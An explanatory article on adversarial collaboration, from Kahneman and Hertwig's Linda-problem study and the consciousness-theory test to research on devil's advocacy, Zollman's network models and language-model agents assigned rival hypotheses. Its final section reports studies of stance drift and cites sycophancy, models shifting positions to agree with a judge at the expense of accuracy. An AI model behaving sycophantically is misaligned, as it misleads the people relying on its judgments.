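# Language-model agents assigned rival hypotheses as adversarial collaborators

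## Adversarial collaboration among scientists and its version with language-model agents

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views on a question design a study together, agree beforehand what each possible result would mean, and publish the outcome jointly. This replaces the more usual exchange in which one group publishes a finding, another publishes a critique, and the first writes a rejoinder. Psychologists have used adversarial collaboration to study regret, loss aversion, political prejudice and parapsychology, and neuroscientists have used it to test theories of consciousness. In a newer version, language models take the place of the scientists. Several copies of a model are each told to defend one of the rival hypotheses, and they then argue over how to test them.

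The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration". According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), he came up with the approach while settling a theoretical feud with his colleague and wife, Anne Treisman. When he and two co-authors presented the method as new in 2001, Edwin Locke wrote to them that it was good but not new, and their journal printed an *Erratum* (2001). Locke had used a similar method with two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, on their dispute about goal setting, and the three published the result in 1988.

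### The procedure

The argument for adversarial collaboration is that a researcher's choices can do much to determine an experiment's result before any data exist. Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, reviewed more than 400 published experiments on consciousness and found that he could largely predict which theory an experiment would support from its design alone. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers pick the tasks and measures that seem sensible to them, and what seems sensible depends on what they already believe. An opponent involved at the design stage has a reason to object to those choices while there is still time to change them.

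The fullest early statement of the rules comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, who took Kahneman's original protocol and revised it after their own mishaps. In outline it runs like this:

1. The parties state rival predictions. Someone who feels tempted to write a critique of a recent paper proposes a joint study instead, and the two sides look for a result on which their theories disagree.
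2. They agree on the measures and the design. If they dispute each other's unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
3. They register what each result would mean. Each side tries to name results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and says in advance how it would interpret a result that went against it.
4. If the differences run deep, they appoint an arbiter, a colleague whom both trust.
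5. They run the study, to deadlines, expecting it to be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment.
6. They publish together. Where they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand.

The registration step goes further than ordinary preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan of their analysis before they collect data. That plan fixes what they will compute, but two sides can agree on a computation and still disagree about what it showed. The arbiter therefore also records how each side promised to interpret the results, so that neither can misremember this later.

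The arbiter also referees disputes over design, collects and controls the data, monitors the length of the separate discussions and has the casting vote on where to publish. If one party refuses to cooperate once the results are in, the arbiter may publish with the other party alone and report the circumstances.

### A dispute about the word "and"

Mellers and her co-authors followed these rules in a study of the "Linda problem". Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a bright, outspoken woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most participants judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is an error because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Psychologists call it the conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky explained it by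 representativeness, meaning that people judge how well Linda resembles the typical member of a category and report the resemblance as a probability.

Other psychologists had argued that the error shrinks or disappears when the question asks for frequencies ("how many of 100 women like Linda are...?"). Kahneman and Tversky replied that it survives if separate groups judge the two categories, so that nobody sees both and notices that one contains the other. Ralph Hertwig then objected that "and" is ambiguous. "We invited friends and colleagues" refers to everyone who is either, and some participants might have read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way. In his experiment in Munich, participants estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers (132 on average) and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists" (337). When the second category was worded as "bank tellers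 who are active in the feminist movement", the average fell to 125 and the effect disappeared.

The two sides then collaborated, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that it had misled his participants. He agreed with Hertwig that "who are" would remove the effect, because he thought the phrase was a strong hint. Hertwig then proposed a wording on which they disagreed, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He predicted that it would produce no conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would. Mellers collected the data in three experiments, with averages of 108, 96 and 40 participants per group. The experiments differed in the number of filler items, which were other categories (such as high school teachers) that participants also judged. These are the mean estimates that Mellers and colleagues reported, out of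 100 women like Linda; an asterisk marks a statistically significant conjunction effect.

| Wording | One filler item | No filler item | Five filler items, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank tellers" alone | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| joined by "and" | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| joined by "and are" | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| joined by "who are" | 34.6* | 23.1 | not included |

With one filler item, Kahneman's prediction held, but "who are" also produced the effect, which neither man had expected. A parallel story about a man named James showed no effect with any wording. The collaborators suspected the filler items, so Hertwig used his turn to remove them. His prediction then held for both Linda and James, as the effect appeared with "and" but not with "and are". Kahneman used his turn to add five filler items and a ranking task, and the effect with "and are" returned.

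None of the three had foreseen this pattern, and they interpreted it differently. Kahneman wrote that the experiments with filler items had refuted the ambiguity hypothesis, but admitted that the experiment without them had surprised him completely. He suggested that people think more analytically when they judge a category in isolation, and proposed testing this by distracting participants, which should make the error return. Hertwig pointed out that adding five filler items had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the estimate for the conjunction. A researcher could therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the filler. He no longer claimed that ambiguity explains all the results, only those without filler items.

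Both men ended with narrower claims than they had started with. The finding that narrowed them came from the extra turns, when each man had just seen a result he did not like and looked for the reason. A later replication was less favorable to Hertwig. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, ran a preregistered version with 1,032 participants and found the effect for Linda, no effect for James and no support for the ambiguity account. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

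### Two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent adversarial collaboration took seven years and dozens of scientists, far more than the three people and some questionnaires the Linda study needed. In March 2018, the Templeton World Charity Foundation helped bring 14 people to a weekend workshop in Seattle because so many theories of consciousness were still under consideration. The participants included Stanislas Dehaene, the main developer of global neuronal workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory. Dehaene holds that information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, picks it up and broadcasts it to other areas. Tononi identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system causally affect one another as an integrated whole, and he expects to find the wiring this requires mainly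 at the back of the cortex.

Negotiations went on for another nine months. Hakwan Lau, a third theorist at the workshop, favoured higher-order theories, which also assign a role to the front of the brain. The group never found predictions that would separate his position from Dehaene's and left it for another project. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) is the published plan for testing the remaining two theories. The theories' proponents endorsed the predictions, and the plan specified in advance which results would support a theory, which would refute it, and which would only challenge it because a weakness of the method might explain them. Laboratories with no allegiance to either theory were to collect the data.

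*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reported the first experiment in *Nature*. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and asked them to watch for particular targets. They recorded brain activity with three techniques, including electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. The theorists took no part in collecting or analysing the data. The registered predictions concerned where the brain holds the content of an experience, how activity behaves while the experience lasts, and which regions synchronise.

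As for location, the researchers could tell from activity at either the front or the back of the brain whether a person was looking at a face or an object. They could tell which way a face was turned from activity at the back, but hardly at all from the front. On timing, Dehaene's side had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it vanishes. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. Tononi's side had predicted activity at the back for as long as the picture stayed up. Only 25 of 657 electrodes there showed it, but that was enough to meet the agreed criterion. His side had also predicted lasting synchrony between visual areas, which did not appear. The prefrontal synchrony that the workspace theory requires was also missing on the registered measure, although an exploratory measure found it.

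Both camps had therefore agreed to a prediction that failed, and neither conceded. Kahneman, who mentored the project's leaders, had warned them that adversaries do not change their minds and that when a result goes against them, "their IQ leaps 15 points". When the team presented the findings in New York in June 2023, Melanie Boly, a supporter of Tononi's theory, said that they corroborated its overall claim and attributed the missing synchrony to limited sampling. She had some grounds for this, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Dehaene said he was happy with the results too. According to Quanta Magazine, he attributed the missing second burst to participants letting their minds wander before the picture disappeared.

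In the *Nature* article, the neutral researchers set out how the results bear on the registered predictions, each camp adds its own interpretation, and Ferrante and colleagues decline to name a winner. They had also anticipated how a theory could survive failed predictions. Nobody can yet test the mathematical core of either theory directly, so the experiment tested claims about brain regions, which a theorist can revise while keeping the core. The registration specified which results would count against a theory, but not what a theorist would then have to give up.

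Scientists outside the project were harsher. Lau reviewed the paper for *Nature* and judged that the project had not tested the theories in a meaningful way. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. According to The New York Times (2025), Tononi and his colleagues answered that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who admired the study, told the newspaper that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Tononi co-wrote, describes a plan to compare the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

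### The view from the participants

Stubbornness of this kind seems to be common. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had taken part in 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. The survey asked whether either side had changed its views. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Nobody said that the results had favoured the opponent, and five people complained that the opponent had not changed their views enough. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them only under the right conditions, and nobody rated the resulting paper below their other work.

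These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Everyone who replied came from a project that had been published or was close to it, and people whose collaborations collapsed may well remember them differently. The researchers also relied on participants' memories of their beliefs, which no one had measured before and after the collaborations. Still, because the sample favours satisfied participants, it is more telling that so few reported a real change of mind.

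If the participants are right, the benefit lies mostly in the study design. The three arbiters in the sample watched each team propose the study it would have run on its own, and concluded that the teams would have reached confident and contradictory results. When the teams worked together, the methods became more careful and the conclusions more modest. The arbiters also spent much effort on diplomacy, pausing heated meetings and sometimes moving the two sides into separate email threads. One arbiter hid the experimental conditions from herself until she had finished the analysis and written up the results.

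Isch and colleagues recommend the method but say it works best where a genuine, well-defined disagreement exists. They think even the vested interests of senior scholars can be useful, because someone with a stake in a theory makes sure that the study represents it fairly. But they also suggest that organisers could recruit less central supporters when a theory's leading proponents refuse to take part. This makes the role of defending a theory depend less on conviction, and language models allow researchers to assign that role without requiring any conviction.

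### The version with agents

A language model is a program that calculates which word or part of a word is likely to come next in a text. It adds one, then repeats the calculation on the longer text. Training sets the numbers inside the program, called weights, that govern this calculation. Apart from its weights, the model can use only the text it is currently processing, called its context. This includes any documents supplied, the conversation so far, and the instruction, a passage that tells the model what to do or what part to play. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps. Some of its output is commands, such as "run this analysis" or "send this message". Other software carries out the commands and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there.

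A user can run many instances of one model at once, each with its own context. To recreate the Linda dispute, the user could instruct one instance to defend the view that participants misread "and", and another to defend representativeness. The two would exchange messages, write down their predictions, and agree on wordings and filler items. A person or a third instance could serve as arbiter. Ordinary software could lock the predictions in a file before any data came in. Researchers have built systems that automate parts of this procedure.

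Each of the two instances is an assigned advocate, meaning that it defends a hypothesis because it was instructed to, regardless of what it would have concluded on its own. Its stance is the position it states or acts on at a given moment. The model's prior is the answer it tends to give when asked the question many times with no assigned role. Two instances of one model, a homogeneous pair, share that prior and everything else learned in training, and differ only in a few sentences of context. If the model leans towards representativeness, the advocate for ambiguity argues against its own prior from the first message. A heterogeneous pair, built on two different models, may or may not have different priors on the question.

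This arrangement resembles multi-agent debate, in which several instances answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The aim is normally a single better answer, and the debate can end without any instance consulting new evidence. Sometimes a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. An arbiter in an adversarial collaboration instead settles disputes about the design, and the data are used to test the hypotheses. The advocates therefore have to keep disagreeing at least until the data arrive, because if they agree sooner, they have no rival hypotheses left to test.

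Much of the human procedure transfers easily to agents. They can meet deadlines and keep records, and an operator can keep them from seeing the data more reliably than an arbiter can keep a scientist from seeing it. The opposition is harder to reproduce, because adversarial collaboration among scientists selects people who already disagree, usually in print and for years. Hertwig, for example, had run his own experiment to challenge Kahneman's interpretation before the two worked together. An agent's disagreement comes from an instruction given seconds before the work begins.

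That difference could help or hurt. Real conviction led both camps in the consciousness study to explain away their failed predictions, and an advocate with no reputation to protect might concede a lost point more easily. But conviction also kept the theorists arguing over the design for nine months and gave Hertwig and Kahneman a reason to keep investigating after a bad result. An agent that objects only because it was told to might accept a weak test or drop its objection as soon as the other side pushes back. The same doubt arises with people, and psychologists have compared assigned with authentic dissent in groups. For language models, the question is which of the opponent's jobs an assigned advocate can do and which require real belief in the hypothesis.

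## What real commitment adds that an assigned role may lack

A scientist who believes a hypothesis does several useful things for a joint study without being asked:

1. Believers search for evidence against the other side, which pushes the other side to search as well.
2. They refuse measures that would put their hypothesis at an unfair disadvantage.
3. They keep working on a hypothesis that most colleagues have dropped, so that it survives long enough for someone to test it properly.
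4. When they concede, others learn something, because everyone knows that the concession was hard to get.

An operator can instruct an agent to do any of these things, and for some of them it may be enough that the agent does them, even if it does not believe its assigned hypothesis.

### Mill and the devil's advocate

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for hearing from believers in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Outside mathematics, he argued, there is usually something to be said on the other side. Even in the natural sciences, a rival explanation often fits the same facts, and someone who cannot show why it is wrong does not understand the grounds for his own opinion. In morals and politics, Mill thought, three-quarters of the case for any disputed view consists of rebutting what appears to favour a different one. A person therefore needs to know the opposing arguments,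 and learning them from teachers who also supply the refutation is not enough. He must "hear them from persons who actually believe them" and who defend them as well as they can.

Mill wanted to hear arguments from people who believed them, who would put them most persuasively, but a few lines later he allowed a substitute. If an important truth has no opponents, he wrote, we must imagine some and supply them with the best arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". His example of diligence, Cicero, was also an advocate who, to win in court, studied his adversary's case at least as hard as his own. On this argument, belief matters because it guarantees effort and skill, so someone who brought both to a case without believing it would do almost as well.

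The phrase "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts that the Church abolished the traditional post in 1983 but, when it considered Mother Teresa, invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against her. Hitchens had called her a fraud and meant it. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that it examined the evidence more carefully because of him.

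### Experiments with appointed and real dissenters

Nemeth had doubted for years that an appointed critic could replace a real one. In 1998 she began to test this with Connell and two other graduate students at Berkeley. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands between "$1 to $75,000" and "over $525,000". A pretest had shown that people would favour a low award, and every participant chose one below $150,000.

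The messages participants read were preprogrammed. In one condition, everybody else agreed with the participant. In another, one group member argued for a high award as his own opinion. In the third, he made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case material or other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favour of the view they already held, which psychologists call bolstering, even though a devil's advocate is meant to make people question their view.

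Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the experimenters' accomplice typed the same scripted comments in every group. In some groups she appeared as an authentic dissenter. In the others she appeared as a devil's advocate who privately agreed with the majority, who privately believed what she was arguing, or whose own opinion was unknown. Afterwards the participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Only authentic dissent increased the number of solutions, and it also made them more creative. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ in their effects, even though one supposedly believed what she was arguing.

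Nemeth's experiments show that an argument has less effect on listeners when the speaker is labelled a "devil's advocate". Nemeth's explanation is that people engage less with someone who is playing a part, since no argument can persuade that person to change position. Nemeth also concludes that role-playing cannot reproduce the effect of conviction, but this goes further than the experiments support. The "authentic" dissenters were following a script too, so only the listeners' view of the speaker varied. Because the script gave everyone the same arguments, the experiments cannot show whether a believer would have found better ones.

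The operator of language-model agents decides what each agent reads, so the instruction that assigns a position to one agent can be left out of the other's context. The second agent would then see no label marking its opponent's position as assigned, and could not discount the position because of that label. Experiments on people cannot settle whether language models discount assigned opponents in the first place.

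In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared genuine dissent with devil's advocacy. They put 201 employees and managers from various organisations into groups of three according to which alternative each person favoured. In some groups all three agreed, and in others a minority disagreed with the majority. They also varied whether a group used a devil's advocate, and then examined what information the groups looked for. Groups tend to seek material that supports the choice they already favour. Genuine dissent countered this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important mediator, so dissent seems to have worked partly by changing how sure people were of their choice.

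These dissenters had their own reasons and spoke without a script, and the others could tell they were serious. Role-players differ from them in all three ways, so the study is better evidence that real disagreement helps than of why it helps. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), a larger experiment with 135 groups, also found that disagreement before a discussion improves the decision. The groups could solve their problem only by pooling information that different members held.

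An assigned role and real disagreement can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, again sorted people into groups of three by their preferences and had them divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Groups often stick with a losing choice or put even more into it, but these groups did so less when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gave people who already had doubts permission to press them, though the result does not establish that.

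Reviews have been more favorable to devil's advocacy than Nemeth is. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the research mixed. Much of the apparent conflict arises because Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth mainly compared a devil's advocate with an authentic dissenter. An appointed critic can be better than no critic and still worse than an authentic one. For many teams of agents, the realistic alternative to an appointed critic is no critic.

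Nemeth makes a partial exception. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she told Ilaria Schlitz about the investment firm Finchwood Capital, which requires a memo against each purchase after it has decided to buy. The writer spends several days arguing that the decision is wrong, then has to defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth called this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without an actual dissenter. The memo adds several days of work to ordinary devil's advocacy, and an operator can demand that work from an agent. The search for counter-evidence may therefore depend less on belief than the scripted experiments suggest, at least if the advocate has to find evidence instead of just talking.

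### Refusing an unfair measure

None of these experiments gave the dissenter a say in how to test a hypothesis, so they don't show whether an assigned advocate would refuse a bad measure, which is perhaps the most valuable thing an opponent does at the design stage.

To refuse an unfair measure, an advocate has to notice that it is unfair and then hold out when the other side presses. Noticing depends mostly on knowledge, and belief does not guarantee it. In the consciousness study, Melanie Boly objected that there were too few electrodes in the early visual areas, but this came up during the discussion of the results, when it could no longer improve the test. An agent that has read the relevant literature might well raise such a point earlier.

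Lawyers can hold out for clients they do not believe, and an agent can do the same for a hypothesis. But an advocate ordered to hold out will object to fair and unfair measures alike if it cannot tell them apart, and an arbiter will soon stop listening. Believers have some protection against this because they expect to win a fair test and so want one. An agent arguing against its own prior lacks that protection. If its only aim is to defend the hypothesis, its best move is to block every test that could go against it. The instruction would have to call for a fair test of the hypothesis as well as its defence, and even then the agent would lack the believer's reason for wanting one.

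### Keeping a minority hypothesis alive

In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Scientists had suggested since 1875 that bacteria might cause ulcers, but after Palmer's study most abandoned the idea and worked on stomach acid instead. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports very successfully, and the authorities eventually fined him. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Robin Warren saw them with a different stain in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall received the 2005 Nobel Prize for discovering that these bacteria are the main cause of ulcers.

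The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, points out that this could have happened without anyone behaving badly. Each researcher followed what looked like the best evidence, so hardly anyone produced new evidence on the hypothesis that was right. To find out when this happens, Zollman built a model that resembles a gambler's choice between two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates.

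In the model, scientists choose between two methods. In each round, every scientist applies the method they expect to work better 1,000 times, counts the successes and shares the count with the colleagues in their network. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The true success rates are 0.5 and 0.499, so the better method is hard to identify.

A scientist's belief about a method takes the form of a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and the expected success rate is α/(α + β). After s successes in n trials, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s, so the new expectation is

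(α + s) / (α + β + n).

One can think of α and β as successes and failures that the scientist counts as already seen. The larger they are, the more new data it takes to change the scientist's mind.

A single scientist can get stuck with the worse method. Suppose she expects a success rate of 0.25 from method A and 0.75 from method B, while the true rates are 0.8 and 0.75. She uses B, gets about what she expected and never tries A, so collecting more data on B won't correct her estimate of A.

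Sharing results can spread this error to a whole group. Zollman ran the model for 10,000 rounds with three kinds of network and checked whether everyone had found the better method. In the cycle, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. In the wheel, a scientist at the centre also exchanges results with everyone. In the complete network, everyone sees all the results. The cycle did best and the complete network worst. In the complete network, an unlucky run for the better method reaches everyone at once, so they all switch away from it and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

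Scientists with stubborn priors take longer to switch methods. Suppose two scientists both expect a success rate of 0.5 from the better method, which is its true rate, and 0.49 from its rival. For the better method, the open-minded scientist has a beta prior with α = β = 2, and the stubborn one has α = β = 3,000. Both then see it succeed in only 480 of 1,000 trials, a result at least that poor being expected by chance about one time in nine. The open-minded scientist's expectation falls to 482/1,004, or 0.480, so she switches to the rival, while the stubborn one's falls only to 3,480/7,000, or 0.497, so he stays. He would need seven such rounds in a row to switch, and his results will probably return to normal long before then.

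In the simulations, strong enough priors reversed the order of the networks. When Zollman drew the prior parameters α and β from ranges that went up to about 3,000, the three networks performed almost equally well. With still more extreme priors, the complete network was clearly best, because nobody dropped a method too soon and everyone eventually saw enough evidence to change. Groups with both stubborn members and few connections often failed to agree within the 10,000 rounds. Disagreement has to last long enough to protect a good theory and then end, which is why Zollman calls the useful kind transient. Two agents that exchange all their results form a complete network, so in this model they would need stubbornness to avoid dropping a hypothesis early.

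Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with other settings and found that sparse networks, which limit sharing, helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data per round and two methods that performed almost alike. With six scientists, raising the better method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.51 cut the cycle's advantage over the complete network to about two percentage points, and at 0.53 the advantage was effectively gone. In a group of 100, the cycle always found the better method and the complete network did so 99.12% of the time, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

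Rosenstock and colleagues varied those features but not the strength of the priors, so their criticism applies only indirectly to stubbornness. They also think the more general finding, that a period of disagreement improves inquiry, is robust. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* asks in its abstract whether Zollman's period of disagreement is really decisive. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) adds that mechanisms that preserve disagreement can do harm when they delay agreement on a successful theory. Still, two agents with a small budget and two hypotheses that predict similar results would face the kind of hard problem where early agreement is most dangerous.

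Belief and behaviour are also easy to separate in the model. Its scientists estimate success rates and then choose methods. Stubbornness protects the minority hypothesis only by affecting that choice, so one can change the choice directly. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend that scientists sometimes set aside their preferred method to find out which is better. They also discuss a variant by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which each scientist tries the apparently worse method with a fixed probability. When that probability is high enough, full sharing works better than limited sharing. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, agents who moved to a randomly chosen better solution could outperform agents who always copied the best one. None of these rules requires anybody to believe in the minority hypothesis, and an operator could order an agent to keep testing it for a fixed number of rounds.

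Ulcer research shows why an order to persist would not be enough. An agent that repeated Palmer's test with Palmer's stain would have kept finding nothing. Somebody had to look in a different way, which the model's scientists cannot do because they can only repeat a method. An assigned advocate can supply the persistence, but someone also has to ask why the last test failed.

### What a concession is worth

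Zollman's stubborn scientists are idealised believers. They change their minds slowly but count every result at full value, which real believers often fail to do. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman argued that people feel as if their beliefs followed from their reasons, when they actually accept the reasons because of the beliefs, so refuting the reasons leaves the belief unchanged. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and the same motivation makes a believer a good critic of the other side. Much the same happened in Kahneman's own first adversarial collaboration, with Anne Treisman. He recalled that they designed many experiments together, and most succeeded, but they never agreed on what role attention played in the effect.

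This is the best argument for advocates without a stake. Arguing for a position might itself create a stake, but a large failed replication gives little reason to expect that a role will turn into conviction because someone took it on willingly. Cognitive-dissonance theory predicts that people who freely choose to write an essay against their own opinion feel uncomfortable and then shift towards what they wrote, more than people who had little choice. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest test of this prediction, in which 39 laboratories recruited 4,898 participants and did not replicate the effect. This result does not rule out that people are sometimes persuaded by their own advocacy.

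An advocate's concessions are informative only to the extent that they are more likely when the hypothesis is false than when it is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a committed theorist concedes 10% of the time when the hypothesis is false and 1% of the time when it is true. After a concession, an observer who began at even odds should be about 91% confident that the hypothesis is false. However, the theorist would not concede in 90% of the cases where the hypothesis is false. If a compliant agent instead concedes 90% of the time when the hypothesis is false and 60% of the time when it is true, its concession should raise the same observer's confidence that the hypothesis is false only from 50% to 60%.

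A third advocate might concede in 80% of cases when the hypothesis is false and in 8% when it is true. Its concessions would be as informative as the theorist's and, for false hypotheses, eight times as frequent. The calculation doesn't include whether the advocate believes the hypothesis. Belief matters among people because observers rarely know these rates and have to guess them from how much a person stands to lose by conceding. An operator can estimate an agent's rates directly by assigning it the same role many times, with evidence that refutes the hypothesis in some runs and supports it in others.

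## How well a model holds a position it has been given

An operator can test how readily an assigned advocate concedes only if the advocate keeps its position until the evidence warrants conceding. Many agents don't, and their stance often moves away from the one in their instructions over a conversation, which is known as stance drift. How far it moves depends on the model, the role and how the stance is measured.

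### Four ways to measure a stance

The most direct way to check whether an agent holds its assigned position is to read what it writes. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had a separate model score each statement in a political debate from 1 (strong disagreement with a proposition) to 7 (strong agreement). These public statements matter to the opponent because it reads nothing else. But they reveal little about what the model believes, because a model told to argue for gun control will usually do so.

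A private rating partly avoids this problem. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) interrupted their debates to ask every agent for a rating from 0 to 10, and kept the questions and answers out of the conversation. No agent saw another's ratings or its own earlier ones, so the ratings could not influence the debate. But an agent's private rating can differ from what it says in public, and that difference would warn an operator that the agent is about to abandon its position.

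The agent still has its role in its context when it produces the rating, so it may be answering in character. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tried to separate the rating from the role by asking for both the agent's current stance on a statement and how correct the statement was, given the conversation so far. They expected the role to have less influence on the second question, but the results were very similar. The comparison cannot show whether the role shaped both answers or the conversation had moved both.

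In Ricaud and Galushko (2026), *Can AI agents make law?*, agents with different political characters drafted a constitution and then voted for or against each provision. A vote is harder to hedge than a paragraph, and it resembles an advocate approving a design or registering a prediction. But a vote in favour may only mean that the character did not care about the provision, and a vote does not show how close the agent's decision was.

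Researchers can also let the model choose a side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told models that they would have to persuade a judge and asked which of two positions they wanted to defend. Without information about the judge, the models rarely chose a position that went against their prior beliefs. They did so much more often when the researchers described a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view. Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, or excessive agreement with a user or another agent at the expense of accuracy. That label may be a little harsh, since the models were told to persuade this particular judge and switching sides was a sensible way to do it. Either way, a model's choice is evidence of what it believes only if it has no other reason to choose that side.

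So none of the four measures directly shows what a model believes. Each is more useful to an operator who also knows the model's prior, because they can check whether a wavering advocate is moving towards it.

### Partisan agents on GPT-3.5

Taubenfeld and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could stand in for people in studies of political persuasion. They had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and gave each partisan agent one story as its instruction. A third agent, the Default agent, was told only "You are an American", so its ratings indicated the model's prior. The agents spoke in turns and rated how serious the problem was before the debate and after every round. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different life stories and averaged the ratings.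 The main results come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, behaved similarly.

The Default agent hardly moved, and the partisans moved towards it. Most of the change came in the first round, and little after the third. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the Default agent was close to the Democrat, and the Republican gave up much of its position. On illegal immigration, the Default agent favoured neither side, and both partisans moved towards the middle.

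The partisans still drifted in the same direction when the researchers removed the Default agent, so persuasion by two agents outnumbering the third cannot alone explain the drift. When the researchers paired two Republican agents, both became more moderate, with or without the Default agent. Like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing government policy.

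The Republican pairs are the most informative case, because compromise cannot explain them. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard account of how opinions change in groups, a person's next opinion is a mixture of what the group thinks now and what that person thought at the start:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − λ_i) x_i(0)

Here x_i(t) is the opinion of person i after t rounds. The weights w_ij add up to 1 and measure how much attention i gives each member j, and λ_i, between 0 and 1, is i's openness to influence. Every new opinion is an average of earlier ones, so no opinion can move outside the range of the starting ones. For example, two agents that both start at 3 on a ten-point scale stay at 3.

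Suppose that the last term contains a hidden anchor of 7 instead of the starting opinion, and that λ is 0.5. Two agents that both start at 3 move to 5, then 6, then 6.5, and continue towards 7. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) estimated such anchors from how agents' opinions changed during discussion. In some model families, the anchor matched the agent's initial opinion, and opinions stayed within the starting range. In others, the anchor lay elsewhere, and the agents' support for the correct answer moved outside that range. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not fit this formula to their debates, but their Republican pairs moved as if they had an anchor outside their life stories.

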